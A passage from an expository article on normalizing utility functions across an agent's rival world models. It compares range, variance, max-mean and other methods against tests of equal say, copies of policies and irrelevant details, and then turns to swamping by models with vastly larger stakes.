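| Mean absolute difference | $\sum_{\pi,\rho} q(\pi)\,q(\rho)\,\lvert V(\pi)-V(\rho)\rvert$ |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | $\sum_\pi q(\pi)\,\lvert V(\pi)-m\rvert$ |

If $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the values of the statistic in the two models, the exchange rate is

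$$k = \frac{S_1}{S_2}.$$

For the variance method, $S$ has to be the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, because dividing by it cancels the arbitrary unit. Multiplying a model's utilities by 100 multiplies their standard deviation by 100 but their variance by 10,000, so utilities divided by the variance would still depend on the unit.

Three or more models can't give contradictory exchange rates here, as they could when the agent picked a separate anchor for each pair. The rate between models $i$ and $j$ is always $S_i/S_j$, so

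$$k_{12}\,k_{23}\,k_{31} = \frac{S_1}{S_2}\cdot\frac{S_2}{S_3}\cdot\frac{S_3}{S_1} = 1.$$

Economists call range normalization the zero-one rule, because one can set everyone's worst option at 0 and best at 1. Ted Lockhart proposed the narrow version for moral theories in 2000, as the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. The philosopher Daniel Hausman had argued in 1995 that the zero-one rule is the only way to compare people's utilities if the numbers merely represent the strength of their preferences. But the other methods need no more information about preferences than the zero-one rule does, only weights for the options.

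Critics of the zero-one rule introduced max-mean and mean-min to show that the rule was arbitrary. Sepielli asked why Lockhart had equalized the maximum and minimum rather than, say, the mean and the maximum. Amartya Sen had made a similar point about social welfare in 1970, writing that one could just as well set the worst option at 0 and the sum of the utilities of all the options at 1. With $n$ equally weighted options, that sum is $n$ times the gap between the mean and the worst option. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that Sen's rule is therefore the same as mean-min when every utility function covers the same number of options, which is the case for world models that share the same policies.

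Cotton-Barratt and colleagues proposed the other three methods. Variance gives extra weight to policies far from the mean, because it squares their distances. Mean absolute difference is the average gap between two policies drawn at random. Mean absolute deviation from the median, or median deviation for short, is the average distance from the middle policy.

### The four policies under each method

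In the four-policy example, each policy has a weight of 1/4. The small model assigns 10 to A and B and 0 to C and D, so its range is 10 and its mean is 5. Every policy is 5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 5. Two policies drawn at random, with repeats allowed, differ by 10 half the time and by 0 otherwise, so the mean absolute difference is 5 too. Any value from 0 to 10 is a median, and the average distance from it is 5 whichever value we choose.

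The large model assigns 0, 100, 100 and 900, with a mean of 275 and a median of 100. Its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{275^2 + 175^2 + 175^2 + 625^2}{4}} = \sqrt{131{,}875} \approx 363.1.$$

The gaps across all 16 ordered pairs of policies add up to 5,400, so the mean absolute difference is 337.5. The distances from the median are 100, 0, 0 and 800, which average 225.

As before, B beats D when the odds on the small model exceed $80k$:

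| Method | Small model | Large model | $k$ | B beats D above a credence of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-mean | 5 | 625 | 0.0080 | 0.390 |
| Range | 10 | 900 | 0.0111 | 0.471 |
| Variance (standard deviation) | 5 | 363.1 | 0.0138 | 0.524 |
| Mean absolute difference | 5 | 337.5 | 0.0148 | 0.542 |
| Mean-min | 5 | 275 | 0.0182 | 0.593 |
| Median deviation | 5 | 225 | 0.0222 | 0.640 |

At even credences, an agent that uses max-mean or range should choose B, and an agent that uses any of the other four methods should choose D.

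The methods differ in how they treat D, which is far better than the other policies in the large model. Max-mean uses D's full distance above the mean. This gives the large model a big statistic, so each of its units counts for little. The median deviation averages D's distance of 800 with three other numbers, so the large model's statistic is much smaller and D's advantage counts for more.

Still, the six thresholds are fairly close together compared with what a free choice of unit allows. On the raw numbers, the agent needed a credence of about 0.988 in the small model to choose B. With every method here, it chooses B if that credence is above 0.64 and D if it is below 0.39. An agent that is 90% sure of the small model would therefore choose B whichever method it used, but not if it didn't normalize at all.

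Changing the normalization set can matter as much as changing the method:

| Normalization set | Threshold with range | Threshold with variance |
|---|---|---|
| All four policies, equal weights | 0.471 | 0.524 |
| C removed | 0.471 | 0.484 |
| D counted twice | 0.471 | 0.489 |
| D weighted 0.1 and the others 0.3 each | 0.471 | 0.607 |
| Only B and D | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Removing C changes the variance method's recommendation at even credences from D to B, even though the agent should never choose C. Counting D twice has the same effect, for instance if the agent could carry it out with either hand and treated these as separate policies. With a measure, the two versions of D would split its weight of 1/4, and the threshold would stay at 0.524.

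Reducing D's weight makes the agent more willing to choose D. Most of the spread in the large model's utilities comes from D, so the lower weight reduces their standard deviation from 363 to 254. D is still better than B by 800, and dividing by the smaller standard deviation makes that advantage larger after normalization. Weighting policies by complexity could therefore favour a complicated policy with an unusually high payoff.

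Armstrong's formal post considers requiring the normalization to stay the same when the agent removes policies it should never choose, such as A and C. The table shows that equal weights fail this test. Removing both policies from the start would leave only B and D. Weighting each theory's preferred policy, as the comment proposed, leads to the same two policies if we break the small model's tie between A and B in favour of B. With only B and D, every method recommends following the more probable model.

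### When the statistic is zero or infinite

If a model assigns every policy the same utility, the statistic used to normalize it is zero, so the agent can't divide by it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave such a utility function as it is, since adding the same number to every option doesn't change the choice. Under Lockhart's principle, every option instead counts as maximally right according to such a theory, which makes no practical difference either.

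After normalization, even a tiny difference between policies gives a model its full influence. If the large model assigned 0, 0, 0 and 0.001 to the four policies, normalizing would treat these numbers just like 0, 0, 0 and 1,000. This is reasonable if the model's unit of utility is arbitrary, because the two sets of numbers then represent the same preferences. It is harder to accept if the 0.001 means that the choice of policy hardly affects anything the agent cares about, as in the example of the one-in-a-billion chance.

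If there are infinitely many policies, one for each whole number, the agent can't give them all the same positive weight, because the weights have to add up to 1. It can use shrinking weights, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. MacAskill and colleagues see this as another advantage of a measure. A measure also lets them apply variance to many unbounded theories, which may have no best or worst option. Total utilitarianism is one, because adding a happy life always makes the world better and adding a miserable one always makes it worse. Its range is infinite if one includes worlds of every size, but its variance can still be finite if extreme options have low enough weights.

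Say policy $n$ has weight $1/2^n$, for $n = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. Whether a method works depends on how fast the utilities grow:

| Utility of policy $n$ | Mean | Variance | Methods that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n$ | 2 | 2 | All except range and max-mean |
| $(\sqrt{2})^n$ | About 2.41 | Infinite | Mean-min, mean absolute difference, median deviation |
| $2^n$ | Infinite | Infinite | None |

Mean-min works in the first two cases only because these utilities have a lowest value. Mean-min, range and max-mean all fail for a function that is unbounded in both directions.

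In the last case, an agent could make the variance of $2^n$ finite by using weights that shrink faster, such as weights proportional to $1/8^n$. But weights proportional to $1/16^n$ give a different variance and therefore a different exchange rate. The influence of a model with unbounded utilities can thus depend on how quickly the prior shrinks for policies the agent will almost certainly never follow.

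### What a normalization can claim

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three purposes for these methods. A normalization might be a claim about how the theories really compare. It might be a rule for treating them when making decisions, even if their true comparison is different. Or it might provide a workable scale for theories that have no true comparison.

On the first reading, two models with equal variance over policies have equal amounts at stake on average. MacAskill and colleagues reject this reading because the methods use only the pattern of numbers and ignore what the theories value. If the options are an empty world, 100 humans, and 100 humans with 800 animals, the utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures has five times the range of the one that counts only humans. Equalizing the ranges then makes the same 100 humans worth 100 on the humans-only theory and only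 20 on the other. Yet a person who thinks that humans have the same value on both theories doesn't seem to be making a mistake.

The objection applies directly to world models. If a large model adds distant inhabited planets to those in the small one, equalizing the ranges can make a life on Earth worth less in the large model just because the agent's policies affect other lives too. The article reports disagreement among its authors about whether equal say has any bearing on true comparisons.

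On the second reading, one model may really have higher stakes, but normalizing limits its influence anyway. The analogous person is a "utility monster", whose preferences are so strong that they would dominate every collective decision. One might scale down that person's utilities out of fairness, without denying that the preferences are strong. Fairness to a model is harder to make sense of, since nobody is wronged when a model is outweighed. The main reason to limit a model's influence is to prevent one with a tiny credence and enormous stakes from determining almost everything the agent does.

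This protection can lead the agent to choose a much worse policy by its own standards. Suppose the raw numbers in the four-policy example already share a true unit, perhaps because the agent translated one function from the other. With a credence of 0.9 in the small model, D has an expected utility of 90 and B has 19. Variance normalization recommends B, so the agent gives up 71 units of what it believes is real expected value.

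No such loss occurs on the third reading, because the agent has no true comparison to violate. Range voting, for example, has every voter score each candidate on a fixed scale such as 0 to 10. It treats the voters' scores as comparable to reach an equitable result, without assuming that a 10 means the same to everyone. MacAskill and colleagues use variance only for this purpose.

Normalizing to find a true comparison between two models requires a broad method with fixed weights, because a true comparison can't change from one decision to the next. An agent that only wants a workable scale could use a narrow method if it accepts the possible cycles.

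The third purpose doesn't justify normalizing functions that already share a scale. MacAskill and colleagues keep comparable theories on their common scale and normalize them as a group against the theories they can't be compared with. For example, suppose the agent also considers a huge model that shares the large model's unit and assigns 0, 1,000, 1,000 and 9,000 to the four policies. If the agent normalized the two models separately, their utilities would become identical, and it would lose the tenfold difference in stakes it already knew about.

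A commenter on *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019) raised the closely related problem of how an agent should normalize when it is unsure how large the universe is. One suggestion in that discussion was to normalize separately for each possible size, which gives total utilitarianism less weight in large universes and more in small ones. For example, a total utilitarian might have 1 unit at stake in a small universe and 99 in an equally likely large one. Dividing both by the average of 50 gives 0.02 and 1.98, while normalizing them separately gives 1 and 1.

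Dividing every utility by the same average preserves the agent's original preferences. The agent would still give up everything at stake in the small universe for slightly more than 1/99 of what is at stake in the large one. If each universe's utilities were normalized separately, the agent would demand everything at stake in the large universe in return. It would then be treating uncertainty about the size of the universe as uncertainty about how much each life matters.

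## Testing which normalization treats the models evenly

The six methods don't all recommend the same policy in the four-policy example, and Sen and Sepielli thought any choice among such rules would be arbitrary. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree, and in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* they test the methods against the principle of equal say. Armstrong, who had worked on the problem with them, used different tests, and a different method did best.

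### Why equal say?

The principle is meant to keep the agent neutral about which theory is right. If the agent is very confident in a theory, whatever it is, its method for handling uncertainty shouldn't generally recommend options that are very bad according to that theory. For example, an agent that is 99% sure of the small model shouldn't keep choosing policies that are terrible if the small model is true.

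One objection is that fairness is owed to people, not to theories. As Cotton-Barratt and colleagues put it, one might be unfair to Kantianism by having too little credence in it, but not by letting it lose in the calculation. On this view, if a theory implies that little is at stake, we should represent it that way. The objection seems right when the models already share a unit. When they don't, giving them equal say keeps arbitrary differences in scale from deciding the result.

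With equal weights, all the methods agree when two utility functions assign the same values to policies in different orders. *A permutation argument for comparing utility functions* (Armstrong, 2017) gives an example with five policies and the values −1, 0.5, 2, 3 and 3.5. Every statistic is the same for both functions, so $k = 1$. Armstrong defends this result by treating the agent as having one utility function over five labels and ordinary uncertainty about consequences, because it is unsure which label belongs to which policy.

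A commenter suspected that this result came only from choosing a particular way to match the labels. Armstrong replied that every other matching gives the same recommendation. The commenter still had a point, because the argument assumes that 3.5 is equally good on both functions, which we don't know without a common unit.

### Four patterns of utility

Most pairs of models also differ in how their utilities are spread out. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare four patterns. In a top-heavy theory, most options are close to the best and a few are extremely bad. A bottom-heavy theory is the reverse. In a bipolar theory, options fall into two groups with almost no differences in utility within each, as when violating rights is wrong and everything else is permissible. In an outlier theory, most options are near the middle and a few are extreme in both directions.

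The table gives an example of each with ten equally weighted policies.

| Pattern | Utilities | Max-mean | Mean-min | Range | Standard deviation | Mean absolute difference | Median deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-heavy | nine at 10, one at 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 3 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Bottom-heavy | one at 10, nine at 0 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 3 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Bipolar | five at 10, five at 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
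| Outlier | one at 10, eight at 5, one at 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 2.24 | 1.8 | 1 |

Max-mean divides the top-heavy utilities by 1 and the bottom-heavy ones by 9, so the same gap of 10 counts nine times as much in the top-heavy model. Mean-min does the opposite. But the top-heavy pattern is the bottom-heavy one turned upside down, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject both methods because they see no reason to treat rare, extremely good outcomes differently from rare, extremely bad ones. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong runs the same test by multiplying a utility function by −1, and both methods fail.

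Even so, Armstrong finds max-mean the most appealing method. The mean is what a random policy would achieve, and an agent with a single utility function has to move the outcome from there to the best. The worst policy is irrelevant to that task, and Armstrong worries that a method that depends on it could expose the agent to extortion. This is a reason to treat the best and worst policies differently, though max-mean makes a model influential just because most policies already do well in it.

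Range passes the mirror-image test but treats the bipolar and outlier patterns alike, because it considers only the best and worst options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think this gives bipolar theories far too much influence. Their example is Sophie, who has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose value ranges from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying.

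Under range normalization, breaking the ban is as bad as moving from the top of the utilitarian scale to the bottom. Suppose a happy life counts as 1, a life of agony as −1, and saving Sophie's family as 4. The utilitarian range is 20 billion, so saving the family is worth $4/(2 \times 10^{10}) = 2 \times 10^{-10}$ of that range. Sophie should lie only if her credence in the ban is below about one in five billion, so at 1% she should not lie.

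The example depends on taking the range over all conceivable options at once. MacAskill and colleagues use it against Lockhart's principle, but that principle takes the range over only the options available in each decision. If Sophie can only lie or not lie, her 99% credence in utilitarianism therefore decides in favour of lying. The example is more troubling for an agent that normalizes once over all its policies. Under one of its models, everything the agent cares about might depend on a single event, so that policies fall into two groups, while under another, a few policies have extreme utilities and many have moderate ones.

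Normalizing by variance gives Sophie only limited help, because the result depends on how much weight the rare, enormous outcomes get. Suppose that half of all options, by weight, involve lying. The ban's values for lying and not lying are then two standard deviations apart. With her credences, Sophie should lie only if saving four people is worth more than $2 \times 0.01/0.99 \approx 0.02$ standard deviations of utilitarian value, which requires that standard deviation to be below about 198 lives.

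Normalizing by variance, mean absolute difference or median deviation divides the bipolar utilities by more than the outlier ones, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues wanted, but the three methods differ in how much more. The bipolar divisor is about 2.2 times the outlier divisor for the standard deviation and 5 times for the median deviation. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues have no clear intuition about which ratio is right, so they turn to two more formal definitions of equal say.

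### Distance from indifference

We can treat a model's utilities for $n$ policies as the coordinates of a point, $(v_1, \dots, v_n)$, in $n$-dimensional space. The points that give every policy the same utility form a straight line, and a model on that line has no influence on the agent's choice. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore measure a model's influence by its distance from the line. To give the models equal influence, we rescale their utilities until these distances are equal.

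The result depends on how we measure distance. For ordinary Euclidean distance, we have to minimize

$$\sum_i (v_i-c)^2 = \sum_i (v_i-\mu)^2 + n(\mu-c)^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean. The last term vanishes when $c = \mu$, so the shortest distance is

$$d_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (v_i-\mu)^2} = \sqrt{n}\,\sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation.

The maximum metric counts only the largest difference in any coordinate, $\max_i |v_i-c|$. Whatever $c$ is, either the highest or the lowest utility is at least half the range away from it. Putting $c$ midway between them achieves exactly that distance:

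$$d_\infty = \tfrac{1}{2}(\max_i v_i - \min_i v_i).$$

The absolute metric adds up the differences, $\sum_i |v_i-c|$. If more utilities lie above $c$ than below it, raising $c$ slightly reduces the sum, and if more lie below, lowering it does. The sum is therefore smallest at a median $m$, where

$$d_1 = \sum_i |v_i-m| = n \times \text{median deviation}.$$

Equalizing these distances gives the variance, range and median-deviation methods, respectively. In the four-policy example, the small model is the point (10, 10, 0, 0) and the large model is (0, 100, 100, 900).

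| Metric | Nearest $c$ in the large model | Small model's distance | Large model's distance | $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 275 | 10 | 726.3 | 0.0138 |
| Maximum | 450 | 5 | 450 | 0.0111 |
| Absolute | 100 | 20 | 900 | 0.0222 |

The article equates the Euclidean distance with the standard deviation, omitting the factor $\sqrt{n}$. In its illustration, one theory assigns −4 and 1 to two options, so its distance from the line is about 3.54 but its standard deviation is 2.5. The mistake doesn't affect $k$ when every model covers the same $n$ policies, because the factor cancels. It can matter if the agent averages over decisions with different numbers of options, because average distance gives more weight to decisions with more options than average standard deviation does. Weighting each squared difference by the policy's weight $q$ removes the factor and makes the distance exactly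 $\sigma$.

Max-mean and mean-min don't correspond to any of these distances, because a function and its negative are always equally far from the line. An infinite family of other metrics lies between the absolute and maximum metrics, each with its own normalization. Euclidean distance is the only one in the family that treats all directions alike, so rotating the space leaves distances unchanged. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find this attractive but don't think it settles the matter. A direction in this space is a pattern of preferences over a particular list of policies, so treating directions equally is only as reasonable as the choice of list.

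### What a little extra credence can change

The second definition is based on voting power, the probability that one person's vote decides an election if every way the others could vote is equally likely. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues apply this to theories by starting from near-complete ignorance about the agent's other views, adding a tiny credence $\varepsilon$ in one theory and asking how likely this is to change the decision.

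Let $S(\pi)$ be the total value of policy $\pi$ before the change and $V(\pi)$ its normalized utility in the model that gains credence. The new total is $(1-\varepsilon)S(\pi) + \varepsilon V(\pi)$. Suppose B was ahead of A, but A is better by $g = V(A)-V(B)$ in the model. The extra credence puts A ahead if

$$0 < S(B)-S(A) < \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,g.$$

When $\varepsilon$ is small, the probability of such a near-tie is roughly $\varepsilon f g$, where $f$ is the probability density of $S(B)-S(A)$ at zero, so doubling the gap $g$ doubles the chance of changing the choice. With more policies, we only need to consider the leading policy and one rival, because the chance of a near-tie among three shrinks with $\varepsilon^2$. If every pair is equally likely to be nearly tied for first place, the total chance of changing the choice is proportional to the mean absolute difference.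 Equalizing that chance across models gives the mean-absolute-difference method.

But a decision about a pinprick matters much less to a utilitarian than one about a million deaths. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore prefer to equalize the expected gain from the extra credence. Changing the choice from B to A gains $g$, so the expected gain from each pair is proportional to $g^2$. The average squared gap between two randomly drawn policies is

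$$\sum_{\pi,\rho} q(\pi)\,q(\rho)\,\bigl(V(\pi)-V(\rho)\bigr)^2 = 2\sigma^2,$$

so equal expected gains require equal variances.

In this argument, the gain is measured on the same normalized scale that the agent uses to choose. The same scale is therefore used to make decisions and to judge whether they were fair, but this gives no independent evidence that a gain in one model is as large as a gain in the other.

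The two versions give fairly similar results in the four-policy example. If we equalize the mean absolute difference, extra credence in the large model has an expected gain about 16% higher than the same credence in the small one. If we equalize the variance, extra credence in the large model is about 7% less likely to change the choice than the same credence in the small one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour variance because it follows from what they consider the most natural version of both arguments.

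The proof requires some strong assumptions, including that relabelling the options doesn't change the probabilities for $S$, and that whether one option is available in a decision doesn't depend on which others are. A reader of *Intertheoretic utility comparison: simple theory* objected to a similar symmetry condition in that paper, because policies have an internal structure that relabelling destroys. A policy combines responses to separate observations, so two policies that share most of their responses should usually have similar values. The proof also assumes that the values of different options can vary smoothly and independently enough to have a joint probability density, so the theorem doesn't cover exact copies of a policy, which always tie.

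Leicht (2023), in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, draws a different rule from the analogy with voting, giving every theory the same number of points to divide among the options. The small model's utilities add up to 20 and the large model's to 1,100, so $k = 20/1100$ and B beats D above a credence of 0.593. Adding 1,000 to each of the large model's utilities lowers the threshold to 0.239 without changing that model's preferences. For theories without a natural zero, Leicht allows a choice among non-negative representations, partly to express how high the stakes are. For two world models with arbitrary zeros, that choice brings back the freedom that normalization was supposed to remove.

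### Copies of a policy

Armstrong's second test is whether the scale stays the same when the agent adds a copy of an existing policy. Variance fails it in the case where the agent counts D twice because it can use either hand. With equal weights for all five policies, the standard deviations of the small and large models become

$$\sigma_1 = \sqrt{24} \approx 4.90, \qquad \sigma_2 = \sqrt{168{,}000} \approx 409.9,$$

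so $k$ falls from 0.0138 to 0.0120. That lowers the threshold from 0.524 to 0.489, and an agent with even credences switches from D to B. Range passes the test, because the best and worst utilities stay the same.

The effect on variance depends on which policy we copy and how often:

| Policy copied | Threshold with one extra copy | Threshold with very many copies |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.533 | 0.554 |
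| B or C | 0.541 | 0.584 |
| D | 0.489 | 0.439 |

This matters when an agent adopts a more detailed world model. The new model may split one option into a million by distinguishing a million ways of moving a hand. If most of these are ways of doing D, an agent with a credence of 0.5 in the small model should choose B, and if most are ways of doing B, it should choose D. What the agent should choose therefore changes for reasons unrelated to anything it cares about.

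Deleting exact copies wouldn't solve this. Suppose a finer model assigns the two versions of D utilities of 900 and 900.001. They are no longer copies, so the agent has to count both, and a difference of 0.001 lowers its threshold from 0.524 to about 0.489. Even a slight credence in a third model that distinguishes the two hands would have this effect on the exchange rate between the first two models.

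Economists have also derived range normalization from conditions of this kind. Their rule, "relative utilitarianism", adds up people's utilities after applying the zero-one rule. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) shows that it is the only rule that satisfies weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's axioms for social choice. Karni and Weymark (2024) derive it by adding an impartiality condition to John Harsanyi's axioms for utilitarianism. The condition applies when two people have opposite preferences of equal strength between two lotteries and nobody else has a preference.

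Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, use three conditions: the trade-off between two people should depend only on their preferences, all people should count alike, and redundant options shouldn't matter. An option is redundant if everyone considers it equivalent to some lottery over the others, even if they disagree about which lottery. A copy of D is redundant because it is equivalent to getting D for certain. A coin toss between B and D is also redundant. Adding the coin toss as a fifth policy leaves the range threshold unchanged but lowers the variance threshold from 0.524 to 0.515.

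Börgers and Choo's theorem applies only to cases with at least three people and more than six times as many options as people, so it doesn't directly cover an agent with only two models. They also present their conditions as a description of how a planner might choose, without claiming that a planner should satisfy them. Still, the condition on redundant options is easy to accept for policies, since an agent that can already choose B or D gains nothing important by listing a coin toss between them as another option.

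Range passes these tests because it depends only on the best and worst policies in each model, but that also causes its problem in Sophie's case. Suppose we add a policy E that is worth 0 in the small model and −9,000 in the large one. No sensible agent would choose E, but adding it lowers the range threshold from 0.471 to 0.075. Variance does almost as badly when all policies have equal weight, with its threshold falling to 0.095. If E has a weight of only 0.001 and the other policies share the rest equally, the variance threshold is 0.462, while the range threshold is still 0.075.

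### Irrelevant details

Armstrong's third test concerns observations that make no difference to anything the agent values. Suppose that before it acts, the agent learns which of several situations it is in, and a policy specifies a choice for each. If situation $j$ has probability $r_j$, the policy's utility is a weighted sum of the utilities of those choices. When the choices have independent weights,

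$$\text{range} = \sum_j r_j\,\text{range}_j, \qquad \text{variance} = \sum_j r_j^2\,\text{variance}_j.$$

Now suppose the agent notices the colour of a distant star, which divides one situation with probability $r$ into $m$ equally likely versions. Together, the versions contribute $m \times r/m = r$ times that situation's range, as before. But they contribute $m \times (r/m)^2 = r^2/m$ times its variance, which is $m$ times smaller than before. The variance shrinks because most policies now make different choices for different colours, and their good and bad results tend to average out.

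For example, suppose the agent has a 49.5% chance of facing a decision that matters only in the small model, a 49.5% chance of facing one that matters only in the large model, and a 1% chance of facing one where the models conflict. Every decision has the same spread of utilities in each model where it matters. If the agent can distinguish 100 colours of the star, but only when facing the second decision, the large model's standard deviation falls by a factor of 9.8. After normalization, its utilities then count almost ten times as much as before when the models conflict.

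Armstrong considers this a big worry because the agent can't simply pick out the irrelevant variables and ignore them. The colour of the ink in a proposal or the height of the next animal it sees could affect the exchange rate. Range, max-mean and mean-min all pass the test because the maximum, mean and minimum add up across situations in the right way.

Normalizing by variance works better if the irrelevant detail divides every situation in the same way, because every model's variance then shrinks by the same factor and $k$ stays the same. Normalizing by the mean absolute difference can still give a different result. If the agent always sees one of two equally likely colours before choosing among the four policies, the threshold under that method falls from 0.542 to 0.528.

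The results below are for the three tests with equal weights. Median deviation, which Armstrong didn't include, fails the last two tests in the four-policy example.

| Method | Same scale for a function and its negative | Unaffected by copies | Unaffected by irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Max-mean | No | No | Yes |
| Mean-min | No | No | Yes |
| Variance | Yes | No | No |
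| Mean absolute difference | Yes | No | No |
| Median deviation | Yes | No | No |

### Can better weights repair variance?

The measure that MacAskill and colleagues propose solves the problem of copies if the agent knows how much weight D had before it was split. Suppose one agent starts with four policies, gives each a weight of 1/4 and later discovers a million ways of doing D. A second agent knows about all of them from the start and gives each the same weight as A, B or C. The two agents now have the same models and options, but the first agent's threshold is 0.524 and the second's is about 0.439, so they choose differently at a credence of 0.5. With a fixed prior over the finest descriptions of policies, the order of discovery would no longer matter. But someone would still have to choose that prior, and counting each description equally would give the second agent's answer.

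Splitting weights among copies isn't enough to deal with irrelevant details either. Once the agent can see the star's colour, it has new policies, such as "B if the star is redder, D if it is bluer", that aren't copies of any policy it had before. To keep the variance the same, the agent would have to put all the weight on policies that ignore the colour. Weighting by simplicity partly does this, since a policy that ignores the colour is usually simpler to describe. How much it helps depends on the language the agent uses to measure simplicity.

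Another approach is to let the weights depend on the preferences themselves. *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice* (Nehring, 2018) discusses a similar problem with the Borda rule, which ranks candidates by how often voters prefer them to the alternatives. The rule is very sensitive to near-copies and to candidates that nobody should choose. Nehring shows that suitable weights based on the voters' preferences can make it reliable.

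Armstrong moved in the same direction in 2019, after the exercise in *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*. The new method replaces the random policy in max-mean with a "random dictator", which picks a utility function with probability equal to the agent's credence in it and follows that function's best policy. The method then divides each function by the gap between its maximum and its expected value under the random dictator. Copies of a policy don't affect that expected value, and a policy that isn't best on any function gets no weight, so neither the second version of D nor the disastrous E changes the result.

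The credences now enter the calculation twice, however. In the four-policy example, suppose the small model's best policy is B, breaking the tie with A in B's favour. If the agent's credence in the small model is $p$, the random dictator falls short of the maximum by $10(1-p)$ in the small model and by $800p$ in the large one. The exchange rate is therefore

$$k = \frac{10(1-p)}{800p}.$$

B beats D when $p/(1-p) > 80k = (1-p)/p$, which means $p$ is above 0.5. But the relative weight of the models is the square of the agent's odds. At a credence of 0.9, B's advantage in the small model counts 81 times as much as D's advantage in the large one, instead of 9 times. This could make the agent reject a compromise policy that it would accept if the credences counted only once. Similarly, nine utility functions that nearly agree can each gain extra influence because the others are present.

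Armstrong considered using the square roots of the credences to choose the dictator. In this example, that would only reduce the exponent on the odds from 2 to 1.5. Armstrong found that all the obvious fixes have problems with continuity, either as a credence approaches zero or as two utility functions become identical. He wasn't sure how serious the double counting was.

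## When one world model claims vastly larger stakes

Normalization limits every model's influence, but an agent whose models already share a scale has no reason to normalize them. If one of those models has enormous stakes, that model can determine nearly every choice, even if the agent considers it almost certainly false. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty call this swamping.

### The condition for swamping

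Suppose that policy X is better by $\Delta_S$ in a small model and policy Y is better by $\Delta_L$ in a large one, both measured in the same unit. If the agent's credences in the models are $p_S$ and $p_L$, Y has the higher expected utility when

$$p_L\,\Delta_L > p_S\,\Delta_S, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \frac{p_L}{p_S} > \frac{\Delta_S}{\Delta_L}.$$

With stakes of $10^{10}$ in the small model and $10^{50}$ in the large one, the agent should choose Y whenever its credence in the large model exceeds about $10^{-40}$. That is roughly the chance that a fair coin lands heads 133 times in a row. An agent that starts at even odds would need forty independent observations, each ten times as likely under the small model as under the large one, to bring its credence that low.

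*Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker, 2024) gives a milder example with two moral theories. A moderate theory values one option at 10 and another at 5, and a fanatical theory values them at 5 and 1,000,000. An agent should follow the fanatical theory if their credence in it is above 0.000005. Baker's agent has a credence of 0.00001, so the second option has an expected value of about 15, compared with 10 for the first. The agent should choose the second option despite being 99.999% sure that it is worse.

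The stakes in a world model depend on what the agent can change, not on the model's size in itself. If a universe contains $10^{50}$ people but the agent can help only one of them, the stakes are one person's welfare.

Models with large stakes can also favour different options. Suppose the agent has a credence of $3 \times 10^{-30}$ in a model that favours Y and $2 \times 10^{-30}$ in one that favours X, both with stakes of $10^{50}$. Y then has an expected advantage of $10^{20}$, so the agent should choose Y, and the model with small stakes still doesn't affect the choice.

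### An endless series of larger models

An agent that takes one large model seriously will usually have to consider even larger ones. Suppose that Y is better by $10^n$ in model $n$, for $n = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$, and that the agent's credence in model $n$ is $p_n$. Y's expected advantage is then $\sum_n p_n 10^n$, which is finite only if $p_n$ falls quickly enough as $n$ grows. The table omits the constant factor that makes each set of credences add up to 1.

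| Credence in model $n$ is proportional to | Contribution of model $n$ is proportional to | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $1/2^n$ | $5^n$ | Infinite |
| $1/10^n$ | 1 | Infinite |
| $1/(n \cdot 10^n)$ | $1/n$ | Infinite |
| $1/(n^2 \cdot 10^n)$ | $1/n^2$ | Finite |
| $1/100^n$ | $1/10^n$ | Finite |

The total is finite only if credence falls faster than stakes rise, and the third row shows that it can still be infinite if credence falls only slightly faster. In the last row, credence falls so steeply that the smallest model accounts for 90% of the total.

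If the models disagree about which policy is better, the total may depend on the order in which we add them up. Contributions of $1, -\tfrac12, \tfrac13, -\tfrac14$ and so on add up to about 0.69 in that order. If we take five negative contributions after each positive one, the same numbers add up to about −0.11. Since rival world models have no natural order, the agent can't tell which policy is better. To avoid this, the contributions must have a finite total even if we ignore their minus signs.

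It is hard to make credence fall quickly enough to offset the larger stakes. AIXI uses a well-known kind of prior that bases each hypothesis's probability on the length of its shortest description. A few extra symbols can change a universe of $10^{100}$ people into one of $10^{10^{100}}$. A commenter on Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022) argued that, among computable utility functions, only bounded ones have finite expected utilities under such a prior. For an unbounded function, a short program can pick a target utility at random and then search for an outcome at least that good. The prior gives this program some positive probability, and if high targets are common enough, the expected utility is infinite.

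### Which view takes over in large populations

Swamping can occur without exotic hypotheses. *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord 2017) considers people who are unsure how to value populations of different sizes and who maximize expected moral value. It includes the Total View and the Average View, which rank populations as total and average utilitarianism do. It also includes views that give extra lives diminishing value, and views that count only present people, or only people who will exist whatever we choose. Greaves and Ord assume that each view ranks all populations without cycles and measures how much better one is than another. They also assume that value differences are comparable across the views, but their results for very large populations hold for any fixed exchange rate.

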